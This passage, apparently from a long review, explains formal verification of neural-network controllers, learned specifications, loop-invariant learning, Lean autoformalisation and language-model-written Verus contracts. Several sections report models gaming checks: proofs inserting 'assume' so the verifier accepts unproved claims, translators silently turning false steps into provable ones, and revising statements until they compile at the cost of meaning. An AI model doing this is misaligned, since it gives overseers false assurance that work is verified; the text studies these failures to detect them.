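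At a closing speed of 10, the car needs 10 metres to brake. If the gap is 30 metres, it may hold its speed, because 20 metres will be left after the next step. If the gap is 15 metres, it must brake, because holding its speed would leave only 5. Every permitted action leaves enough room to brake at the next step, so the car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip. The condition p ≥ v²/10, where p is the gap and v is the closing speed, is called an invariant because every step preserves it.

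The verifier then only has to prove that the network chooses a permitted action whenever p ≥ v²/10. Like the ACAS Xu formulas, this is an input-output formula about a single run of the network. Such a formula can establish safety if a proof about the machine's motion shows that the machine stays safe whenever the formula holds. No such proof links the ACAS Xu formulas to the absence of collisions.

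The drawback is a more complicated formula containing v², which linear real arithmetic cannot express. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that first approximates such terms with linear ones, then runs an exact check on the regions where it finds possible violations.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks from a related collision avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. For an intruder in level flight, they considered eight possible previous instructions and left out "clear of conflict" advice. The networks were safe after two of the instructions and unsafe after the other six. In one unsafe encounter, the network's advice switches from climbing to descending, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. When the researchers also allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the two safe cases. The proofs for those two cases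 are correct, but they assume that the intruder stays in level flight, which other aircraft will often not do.

### When the input comes from a camera

ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds as numbers, but a landing system with a camera receives pixels. A closed-loop proof for the landing system would need to describe every image the camera could produce from each position, including in fog, at dusk or over a wet runway. Nobody can write a formula that defines which images show a runway ahead, just as nobody can write one that defines which images show a dog.

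Engineers can divide the problem between a network that estimates a physical quantity from the image and a controller that acts on the estimate. They then assume a limit on the estimate's error and prove that the controller is safe for every error within that limit.

Suppose the following car measures the gap with a camera whose estimate is never wrong by more than 3 metres. The car is closing at 10 metres per second and measures a gap of 22 metres. If the measurement were exact, holding its speed for another second would leave 12 metres, which is enough. But the true gap may be only 19 metres, which would leave 9, so the car has to brake.

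The proof about the controller holds for any error up to 3 metres. It depends entirely on that limit, which developers can only estimate by testing the camera network on images. Some researchers train another network to imitate the camera and include it in the proof, but then the proof depends on how accurately that network does so.

### Checking assumptions during operation

A monitor is a small program that checks a condition while the system runs. Teuber and colleagues use ModelPlex, a method that automatically turns a proved control envelope into a formula the monitor can check. In the car, the monitor would compare each of the network's actions with the envelope. If an action would hold the car's speed when the gap was too small, the monitor could brake instead. This protects the car even if nobody has verified the network, provided that the measurements are right and the car ahead behaves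 as assumed.

A monitor can also test those assumptions. Suppose both cars hold their speeds and the gap closes at 10 metres per second. If each measurement of the gap is off by at most 3 metres, two measurements taken a second apart should show it shrinking by between 4 and 16 metres. If they show it shrinking by 20 metres, an assumption has failed and the car should brake.

But some failures pass this check. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 14 metres in the first second, which is within the allowed range. By then the closing speed is 18 metres per second, and the following car needs a gap of more than 32 metres instead of 10. A camera that always overestimates the gap by 8 metres also passes, because the error cancels when the monitor subtracts one measurement from the other.

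Even when a monitor detects a failure, the system needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can often brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. A monitor that is supposed to recognise unfamiliar images also needs a definition of the data manifold, which, as noted earlier, is missing.

### What a proof can still contribute

Verification researchers do not generally claim that a proof removes all these doubts. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a real system would have to handle manoeuvring intruders, slow pilots and noisy sensors, but argue that it should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A proof under those conditions rules out every failure within the model, including rare ones that random tests are unlikely to find.

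Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, and only verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. Their tool can also map all the unsafe regions, which helps developers retrain a network or decide where a backup controller should take over.

To prove a property, engineers must also state their assumptions precisely. Simulations depend on assumptions about aircraft and sensors too, and on which encounters someone chose to simulate. Engineers can compare a stated assumption, such as "the intruder flies level", with recorded flights or monitor whether it holds in operation.

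This defence is convincing for small controllers whose inputs are physical quantities. It is much weaker for camera inputs, because its most important assumption is that new images will resemble the test images, and nobody can define that resemblance precisely.

### What aviation authorities accept

Formal proofs already have an established role in conventional aviation software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard DO-178C, describes how developers can use formal analysis in place of some tests. Engineers developing such software break requirements down step by step until they reach the code. In a conference paper, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, notes that this process may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

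EASA's detailed requirements for learned models are still proposals. In November 2025 it proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

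EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can be used to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. These are among the objectives in EASA's earlier guidance. The project did not recommend any particular method or tool.

In its conference paper, EASA asks for much more evidence than a proof about the network. It says developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They should also validate the system in normal, abnormal and extreme cases, connect the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor the system after deployment. Much of this evidence concerns assumptions about inputs, sensors and the environment that a verifier does not check.

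The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on example applications and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

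## What is proved when the specification contains a learned model?

The first section described a specification in which a trained detector stands for "there is a pedestrian ahead". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this method, with stop signs as their example. Let D be a detector that fires, meaning that its output is positive, when it recognises a stop sign. Let B be the controller, which brakes when its output is positive. For camera images x, the requirement becomes

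∀x ( D(x) > 0 ⇒ B(x) > 0 ).

Xie and colleagues call D a specification network and the method neuro-symbolic verification, because the specification combines neural networks with logic.

### Two networks in one query

To check the formula, a solver looks for an image on which the detector fires and the controller does not brake. It writes out the ReLU conditions for both networks, gives both the same input and joins everything with "and". The result is just a longer list of conditions for the solver to check.

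For a case small enough to check by hand, suppose each image has been reduced to two numbers between 0 and 1, the amount of red (x1) and the amount of white (x2). Each network has a single unit:

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

d = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) (the detector)

b = ReLU(x1 − 0.5) (the controller)

d > 0, b ≤ 0

If d is positive, x1 + x2 is above 1.5. Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be above 0.5, which makes b positive. The conditions contradict each other, so the formula is true for every input.

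The formula is also true for a faded stop sign with the values 0.3 and 0.9. Both units output 0, so the detector does not fire and the car does not brake, but the formula requires braking only when the detector fires. A red lorry with white lettering might have the values 0.9 and 0.8. The detector would then fire by mistake, and the formula would require the car to brake.

For the car, the answer "unsatisfiable" therefore proves that the controller brakes on every input that makes the detector fire, but nothing in the query connects those inputs to stop signs.

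### The 2022 experiments

Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once. They tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using ten classes of each. The networks were very small, and the traffic sign images had only 16 × 16 pixels.

| Property | Images | Hidden units (checked network + specification network) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a detector for one class fires, the network outputs that class | Digits | 30 + 30 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
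| Same | Signs | 36 + 15 | Proved for all networks |
| If an image resembles the training data, the network is confident in its label | Digits | 10 + 10 | Counterexamples |
| Same | Signs | 10 + 10 | Counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same output | Digits | 60 + 60 | Counterexamples |
| Same | Signs | 105 + 105 | Counterexamples |

Five repetitions and various tolerances brought the total to 2,200 tasks, each limited to 30 minutes on a laptop processor. Only 50 tasks ended in a proof. The many counterexamples are unsurprising, since nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties.

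Xie and colleagues attribute the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the traffic sign images. That explanation is incomplete, because the formula covers every possible input, including noise, and two separately trained networks seldom agree on all inputs. Another possible explanation is that the detectors rarely or never fired, since a detector that never fires makes the formula true for every controller. The paper doesn't report the detectors' accuracy, so the proofs support no conclusion about traffic signs.

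The second property uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the formula covers only images with a small reconstruction error. This made the counterexamples more useful. Those shown in the paper resemble digits, whereas without the autoencoder the researchers could not find any that did.

Other researchers use "neuro-symbolic" for different problems. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study systems in which a network extracts symbols from an input and a second component reasons about their probabilities. They ask whether small changes to the input can alter the system's output, and prove that, under standard assumptions, deciding this exactly is harder than the NP-complete problems described earlier. *Vehicle* (2024) reports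 a proof about a complete program, a car controller that combines a network with ordinary code, in what its developers call a toy scenario.

### A detector that misses 2 per cent of signs

Suppose developers have proved the braking formula and then test the detector on 10,000 images of real stop signs. It fires on 9,800 and misses 200. The proof guarantees that the controller brakes on the 9,800. On the other 200 it might brake every time or never, so it brakes on between 98 and 100 per cent of the images. For any collection of stop sign images,

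share on which the controller fails to brake ≤ share that the detector misses.

The proof holds in any weather, but the share of signs it covers can change. If the detector misses 30 per cent of snow-covered signs, the proof guarantees braking for only the other 70 per cent.

A car photographs each sign many times as it approaches, so the result does not mean that the car stops at 98 per cent of junctions. If misses were independent, the model would miss the sign in three consecutive images only 8 times in a million. But a branch in front of the sign may hide it in every image. Developers would have to measure the miss rate per approach and show that the car brakes early and hard enough.

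The detector's false alarms also cause needless braking. If it fires on 1 per cent of a million images without a stop sign, a controller that satisfies the formula must brake for all 10,000. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but usually adds false alarms.

The developers could also test the controller directly. If it brakes on 9,950 of the 10,000 images, that 99.5 per cent is a better estimate than the 98 per cent from the proof. But the proof also covers images nobody has tested, so anyone who alters a stop sign so that the controller doesn't brake must also make the detector miss the sign. The developers can also repeat the proof after retraining the controller, without labelling new images.

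### Patterns inside the network

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) takes the specification from the network being checked, in order to cover new images, which the small boxes around training images usually miss. In the standard set of handwritten digits, any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest change used in the 2021 verification competition.

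An activation pattern lists some hidden units that must be active and others that must be inactive. In the maximum network from the first section, the pattern "unit 1 is active" selects exactly the inputs with x1 > x2, however far apart they are, and the network outputs x1 for all of them. A pattern also leaves the solver fewer cases to check, because it fixes whether each listed ReLU is active or inactive.

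To build a pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues ran a network on the training images of 1s. They listed every unit that was active, and every unit that was inactive, for at least 99 per cent of these images. Marabou then proved that the network gives the label 1 to every input that follows the pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of 1s, 959 (84 per cent) follow it, and the proof gives no guarantee for the other 176.

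The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. At 100 per cent, fewer units qualify for the lists, so 1,124 test images follow the pattern, but so do inputs that the network labels differently. At 90 per cent, only 126 test images follow it. Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There the researchers combined patterns with boxes around individual images and tried to rule out only one wrong label per image. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.12, they succeeded for three of seven images.

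Geng and colleagues describe the verified pattern as, to some extent, a candidate definition of the digit 1. But the proof only connects the states of some hidden units to the network's own output. If the network mistakes certain 7s for 1s, those 7s may follow the pattern too. No test image of another digit followed the 99 per cent pattern for 1, but between one and four did for each of the other nine digits. The researchers also show an image labelled 7 that they say follows a verified pattern for 1. They argue that the label is wrong because the image looks like a 1 to people as well. They may be right, but that is a human judgement, which the proof cannot supply.

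A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), looks for patterns with as few units as possible. It describes inputs that follow a verified pattern as "provably" belonging to the class, but the proof shows only that the network assigns them to that class.

### Generated images in place of a camera

A learned model can also define the input set. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. They trained a generator to produce a runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, its heading error θ, and z1 and z2, which capture other variation, such as which runway markings are visible. Connecting the generator G to the steering network S gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

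They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and had a verifier bound the steering angle in each:

∀p ∀θ ∀z1 ∀z2 ( (p, θ) in the cell ∧ |z1| ≤ 0.8 ∧ |z2| ≤ 0.8 ⇒ low ≤ S(G(p, θ, z1, z2)) ≤ high ).

They used these bounds to calculate where the aircraft could go next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

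The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Its training data were 10,000 simulator images from 200 metres of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They consider it unlikely that the generator reproduces any training image exactly, so strictly the proof may not cover even those images.

They measured this gap by calculating the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce. They found that an alternative generator was faulty because it apparently produced only views from between the dashes of the centreline. A proof using that generator could be mathematically correct and still fail to cover large parts of the runway.

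Small gaps in coverage also compound in a closed loop. Suppose a generator could produce 98 per cent of the images a camera takes, and the gaps were independent. The proof would then cover every image in only about 72 per cent of 16-image runs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described such generators as the state of the art for verifying controllers that use images.

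### The circularity objection

One objection to these methods is that they use one network nobody fully understands to check another. If neither the controller nor the detector has seen snow-covered signs in training, both may miss them, in which case the solver will find no counterexample. The objection is clearest for activation patterns, where the specification comes from the network it is supposed to check. It does not apply to every specification that contains a network. For example, the networks that Boetius and Leue built by hand for hyperproperties have no training error.

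If the detector is good enough to serve as a specification, the manufacturer could install it in the car and have the car brake whenever it fires. The formula would then be true by design, and no solver would be needed to prove it. Because solvers can handle only fairly small detectors, running one in the car should take little computing power. A proof is more useful when the detector is a shared reference for checking controllers from many manufacturers. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV could provide such references.

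They also recommend training the detector on different data from the controller, preferably with a different architecture. The solver is then more likely to expose the controller's errors, because the detector may recognise signs that the controller misses. But different data do not by themselves strengthen a successful proof, because if the detector misses 2 per cent of signs, the controller may miss the same ones.

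Another reply is to use simpler predicates that people can test separately. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took predicates such as "wheels" and "ears" from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. One of their specifications is that if a classifier outputs "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears. They tested 522 such comparisons on labelled images and tried to verify only those that held for more than 95 per cent of the training images. They state that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the words.

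To keep the proofs small, Mangal and colleagues translated the classifier's internal representation of an image into CLIP's and evaluated the predicates there. This brings back some of the circularity. In one case, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane in the original image but answered "ship" when given the translated representation. Combining simple predicates also combines their errors. If "red", "octagonal" and "has lettering" each miss 1 per cent of stop signs, a formula requiring all three can miss up to 3 per cent.

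For some tasks, developers can avoid learned predicates. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives specifications for networks in computer systems from existing algorithms for the same task, so engineers can compare the specifications with what they know about the task. This method can't specify what counts as a stop sign in a photograph, because no comparable algorithm defines one.

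The most convincing reply is to include the detector's measured error rate in the conclusion. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues (2026) recommend a written contract for each learned component that states its operating conditions and its uncertainty. When those conditions don't hold, the component should report "unknown". They warn against treating a network's description of a scene as the truth, because an error at that stage can invalidate all later reasoning.

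For the car, the contract might state that the detector misses at most 2 per cent of stop signs in daylight with a clean lens. Together with the proof, this implies that the controller brakes for at least 98 per cent of signs in those conditions. The argument is no longer circular, because the people who labelled the test images decided what counts as a stop sign. But the conclusion is now statistical and only as reliable as the test that produced the 2 per cent figure.

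## How are specifications proposed by a learner checked?

The stop-sign formula in the previous section came from a person, and only the detector inside it was learned. A learner can also propose the whole formula. Programmers have long wanted this for loop invariants, which are conditions that hold every time a program reaches the top of a loop. Take a small program that works with whole numbers:

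```
x = 0
y = 0
while x < 5:
    x = x + 1
    y = y + 2
```

An engineer wants to prove that y is 10 at the end. Running this program once would settle the question, but the method below also works when the limit of 5 is an unknown number that a user types in. A formula I(x, y) proves the result if it meets three conditions for all whole numbers x and y:

Start: x = 0 ∧ y = 0 ⇒ I(x, y)

Step: I(x, y) ∧ x < 5 ⇒ I(x + 1, y + 2)

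Exit: I(x, y) ∧ x ≥ 5 ⇒ y = 10

The start condition requires I to be true when the loop begins, the step condition requires it to stay true after each pass, and the exit condition requires it to imply the result. An SMT solver can easily check these conditions for a given I, but finding I is difficult.

### A loop between a learner and a solver

In the ICE method, short for "implication counterexamples", a learner proposes a candidate, a solver checks the three conditions, and each counterexample becomes training data for the next candidate. For the program above, this might go as follows:

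1. The learner receives the first few states of a run, (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), and proposes y = 2x. The exit condition fails at (6, 12), where x is at least 5 but y is not 10. The program never reaches this state, but the candidate allows it. The next candidate has to exclude (6, 12).
2. The learner proposes y = 2x ∧ x ≤ 4, which fits all the data. The exit condition now holds, because no x is both at most 4 and at least 5. But the step condition fails, since one more pass leads from (4, 8), which the candidate allows, to (5, 10), which it does not. Any later candidate that includes (4, 8) must also include (5, 10).
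3. The learner proposes y = 2x ∧ x ≤ 5. It holds at (0, 0). If x is below 5, then x + 1 is at most 5 and y + 2 = 2(x + 1). If x is at most 5 and at least 5, it is 5, so y is 10. All three conditions hold.

According to *LimICE* (2026), which adds a language model to this method, a failed start condition yields a state that the invariant must include, a failed exit condition yields one that it must exclude, and a failed step condition yields a pair of states. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) explains that the pair is necessary because, when only the step condition fails, the solver cannot determine whether the candidate should gain the second state or lose the first. In the example, removing (4, 8) would only move the failure back to (3, 6), and eventually to (0, 0), which the start condition requires.

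Learners differ in how they choose candidates. In an example from *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (2017), the learner starts with the candidate "true" and revises it using counterexamples. LoopInvGen, described in *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019), samples states by running the loop at random and builds each candidate from smaller conditions that it learns separately.

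*Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (2022) notes that the exchange may never end. A poor learner could respond to (6, 12) by adding "x is not 6", then to (7, 14) by adding "x is not 7", and so on forever. Restricting the candidates prevents this. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019), which studies how many rounds a learner needs, lists Houdini among the ICE algorithms. Houdini starts with a fixed list of conditions joined by "and", and deletes those that a counterexample breaks. Suppose the list is y = 2x, x ≤ 4, x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 8. The step from (4, 8) to (5, 10) breaks x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 8, so Houdini deletes both, leaving the right invariant, y = 2x and x ≤ 5. Each failed round deletes at least one condition, so four conditions need at most five rounds.

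### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A machine that a controller adjusts at regular intervals resembles a loop that never exits. Let f(s) be the state that follows state s. A barrier function B gives every state a number and meets three conditions for all s:

s is a possible starting state ⇒ B(s) ≤ 0

B(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(f(s)) ≤ 0

s is unsafe ⇒ B(s) > 0

"B(s) ≤ 0" is therefore an invariant that excludes every unsafe state. In continuous time, a common version of the middle condition requires B to be falling at every state where it equals 0, so that B cannot go from negative to positive along any path.

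A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state s*. Its conditions are

V(s*) = 0

s ≠ s* ⇒ V(s) > 0

s ≠ s* ⇒ V(f(s)) < V(s)

V works like the height of a ball in a bowl, which keeps falling until the ball rests at the bottom. Either function can be a neural network. Suppose a car's steering overcorrects, so that an offset of x metres from the middle of the lane becomes −x/2 after one step. A learner proposes a network with two hidden units:

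V(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(−x).

At x = −1, V is 0.4. The car then moves to 0.5, where V rises to 0.5, so −1 is a counterexample. The learner adds it to the training data, and further training raises the weight from 0.4. If the weight reaches 0.8, V falls from x to 0.4x when the car starts on the positive side, and from 0.8|x| to 0.5|x| when it starts on the negative side. A verifier can then prove all three conditions.

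Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together in such a loop in 2019. Their solver allowed a small tolerance, so they left out a small region around the target, where the Lyapunov function V changes so little that the tolerance would produce false counterexamples. The drone controller benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition also tests whether such a function keeps decreasing.

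Solvers usually check these conditions only inside a box, and a system might leave the box while V is still falling. Engineers therefore choose a limit c such that every state with V(s) ≤ c lies inside the box. Since V never rises inside the box, a system that starts in one of these states cannot leave it. For offsets between −1 and 1 and the weight 0.8, the largest such limit is 0.8, which covers starting offsets from −1 to 0.8. A car that starts at 0.9 would also reach the middle, but this argument does not prove it.

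### Rules learned from past behaviour

An invariant or barrier function can come from any source, even a language model's guess, once a solver has checked it, because the conditions the solver checks are enough to imply the result. A person still has to specify that result, for example by stating that "y is 10 at the end" or by listing the unsafe states.

Specification mining extracts rules from records of what a system has done. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run. Suppose a miner reads the logs of 10,000 car journeys and proposes that braking never exceeds 5 metres per second squared. The proposed rule may hold in the logs only because nobody needed to brake harder. A solver that analyses the controller can detect this by finding an input that leads to harder braking.

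But the limit may be real, either because the designers wanted it for comfort or because a fault weakens the brakes. The solver proves the rule in both cases. If the cause is a fault and developers adopt the rule as the specification, they turn the fault into a requirement, and an engineer who later repairs the brakes will violate it. Only information from outside the logs and the code, such as the designers' intentions, can show which explanation is right.

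### Formal statements that are true for the wrong reason

Language models now translate many mathematical statements and software requirements into formal languages, a task called autoformalisation. A proof assistant such as Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one that the person meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. It gives three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed:

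- The faithful version says that if the set is not empty, there exists an x in it such that for all y in it, f(y) ≤ f(x).
- Another version omits "not empty". It is false, because an empty set has no x.
- A third version swaps the quantifiers and says that for all y there exists an x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of every function, since x can be y itself.

A failed proof may reveal the missing hypothesis. The swapped quantifiers are more dangerous because a prover will quickly prove the resulting statement, which isn't about maxima.

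A statement of the form "if A then B" is also true if A never holds. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a striking case. They started from a correct step of reasoning: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a model trained to write Lean statements. Kimina returned the equivalent of

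∀x ∈ ℕ ( 3^x = 5 ⇒ 3^(x+2) = 51 ),

where ℕ is the set of natural numbers. The powers of 3 with natural exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so none of them is 5. The condition never holds, and the false step becomes a provable theorem. One could prove 3^(x+2) = 0 in the same way. When Kimina received the correct step, it declared x a real number, as it should have.

Developers hope to use such translations to check the reasoning of language models one step at a time. The translator then has to preserve mistakes, or the proof assistant will approve steps that are wrong. To test whether translators do this, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 solutions that human experts had labelled free of errors and divided them into 12,784 steps. They had a language model write an altered version of each step that was false but differed as little as possible from the original. Three other models judged about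 98 per cent of the altered steps to be invalid, and human annotators broadly agreed. Each translator then formalised both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. The translator had introduced an error if the prover refuted its translation of a true step, and had silently corrected one if the prover proved its translation of a false step.

All four translators trained for this task often silently corrected false steps. Goedel, which handled true steps best, made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the models to produce statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer silent corrections.

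The test gives only a lower bound on the number of unfaithful translations. A translator that turned every true step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score. The prover also fails on some statements, and the test does not count translation errors in those.

### Compiling compared with meaning the right thing

Lean rejects a statement if its symbols or types don't fit together. A statement "compiles" if it passes this check. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compares how often an agent's translations compile with how often they are faithful. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's mathematical library, request drafts from another model and read the compiler's error messages. In the October 2026 version of the study, it produced compiling translations for 87.2 per cent of 227 university-level statements. Two language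 models serving as judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. The first version, which used 400 statements, reported 89.5 and 60.5 per cent.

Human reviewers examined everything the judges had rejected and confirmed most of the gap. Of its 29.5 percentage points, 23.8 were real translation errors.

Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With the compiler's error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that revises a statement until it compiles may change what the statement means.

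Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the statements, respectively, and GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83.3 per cent for each. A second review of their 54 rejected translations classified only 4 as translation errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge. Their true error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

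### Specifications for software

A software specification usually consists of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for those inputs. Together they form a contract. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write contracts for 581 programming problems in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The problems came from the competition site Codeforces, where participants submit "hacks", inputs designed to break other people's solutions. The researchers used the official tests and the hacks to check whether each contract accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected everything else.

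They illustrate the possible errors with a simple task: given a sorted list, return the first position of a number k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

- A precondition that requires every number to be larger than the one before excludes valid lists with repeated numbers.
- A precondition that checks only the list's length admits unsorted lists.
- A postcondition that requires a position where k occurs excludes the correct answer −1.
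- A postcondition that accepts any position of k allows the answer 3 for the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The correct answer is 1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, wrote contracts that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8 per cent, and three open-weight models for between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. Writing a program was often easier than specifying what it should do. The researchers had comparable programming results for 187 of the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong contract, and the model had solved 153 of those in Python.

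A specification of a large existing system also has to describe the code that people actually run. *SysMoBench* (Cheng et al., 2026) tests this by having models describe eleven systems, including locks in an operating system and databases that keep copies on several machines, in TLA+, a language for systems in which many things happen at once. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, the benchmark's developers recall asking Claude for a specification of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft. Claude's specification passed the syntax checks and ran without errors, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained little that was specific to Etcd.

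The developers detect such cases by recording real runs of the code and splitting them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. A program then checks whether the specification allows each step. Leading models scored close to 100 per cent on syntax but averaged about 46 per cent on agreement with the code and 41 per cent on the properties the system should have.

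One error was in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by voting. When a server changes its vote, the real code overwrites the old one. The specification kept both, so it described vote counts that could never occur. Proving a property of that specification would not establish that ZooKeeper has the property.

Coding agents have largely closed this gap on the benchmark's systems. The developers' own agent, Specula, now achieves full scores for both agreement and properties. Those scores cover only the behaviour in the recorded runs. In one test of a lock, the recordings never included one of its operations. Because specifications are checked against the code, one that reproduced a bug would agree with the code perfectly, and the same problem arises with mined rules.

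### Checks for assumptions and vacuity

A verifier can report success without proving that the code meets its specification, whether or not the specification is right. Verus, for example, has a keyword, "assume", that makes it accept a condition without proof. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model-written proof for a function that tests whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The proof assumes that every number is below the threshold just before it ends, and Verus accepts it. Developers can catch this by comparing such keywords in the code before and after the model edits it. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that "assume" statements had also concealed weakened specifications.

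The next check is whether the hypotheses can be satisfied. A solver that looked for a natural number x with 3^x = 5 would find none, showing that Kimina's theorem is vacuously true. Another check is whether every possible output satisfies the conclusion, in which case the conclusion places no constraint on the output.

Vacuity checks catch few of the errors that occur in practice. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied several checks to 7,081 machine-written contracts whose programs Verus had verified. The vacuity checks flagged 104 of them, while comparison with an existing reference contract flagged 3,765. One contract, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required only that the result have the right length. For a collection containing the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. This contract passes both vacuity checks because its hypotheses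 can be satisfied and its conclusion excludes many outputs. Most of the models that wrote the contracts were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Current models would probably make fewer errors, but the checks would still miss the same kinds of error.

### Tests with known answers

Examples with known answers would reveal the error with [9] if they included a wrong output of the right length. In the VerusEval study, tests rejected 1,672 of the verified contracts, or 23.6 per cent. Of the 4,749 that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent equivalent to the reference. Some of the others may also be equivalent, since a failed proof does not establish a difference.

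To find out what the tests miss, the researchers made 943 small changes to contracts that had passed the tests and that Verus had proved equivalent to their references. They kept a change only if the program still satisfied the changed contract.

| Change to the contract | Contracts changed | Detected by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes some valid inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Admits some invalid inputs | 62 | 46 |
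| Accepts some wrong outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Demands more of the output than the reference does | 72 | 0 |

The result was zero because the tests took their correct outputs from the existing program, which meets the extra requirement. Suppose a task allows any position of k, but the program happens to return the first. A contract that requires the first position passes every test, even though it would reject other correct programs.

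The choice of tests matters as much as their number. When Agarwal and colleagues used only valid inputs and correct outputs, 76.6 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts passed. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered this to 57.8 per cent. Random testing can supply such cases with little effort. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey reported on their blog, Proofs and Intuitions, in May 2026 that random testing had exposed specifications that required too little in 10 per cent of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code, where the specifications were supposed to be correct.

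### Changing the program on purpose

Mutation testing makes small changes to the program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still satisfies the specification, the specification may be too weak. For example, if an engineer adds 1 to the output of the maximum network, the network still satisfies the rule from the first section, "the output is at least as large as each input", although it no longer computes the maximum. The engineer would then know to add "and equal to one of them" to the rule.

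The result depends on which changes the engineer tries. Subtracting 1 from the output violates the rule, so an engineer who tried only that change would conclude that the rule was strict enough. Mutation also measures only how tightly a specification fits the program. If both contain the same bug, every change to the buggy behaviour violates the specification, so the specification looks good even though it is wrong.

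### Translating back into English

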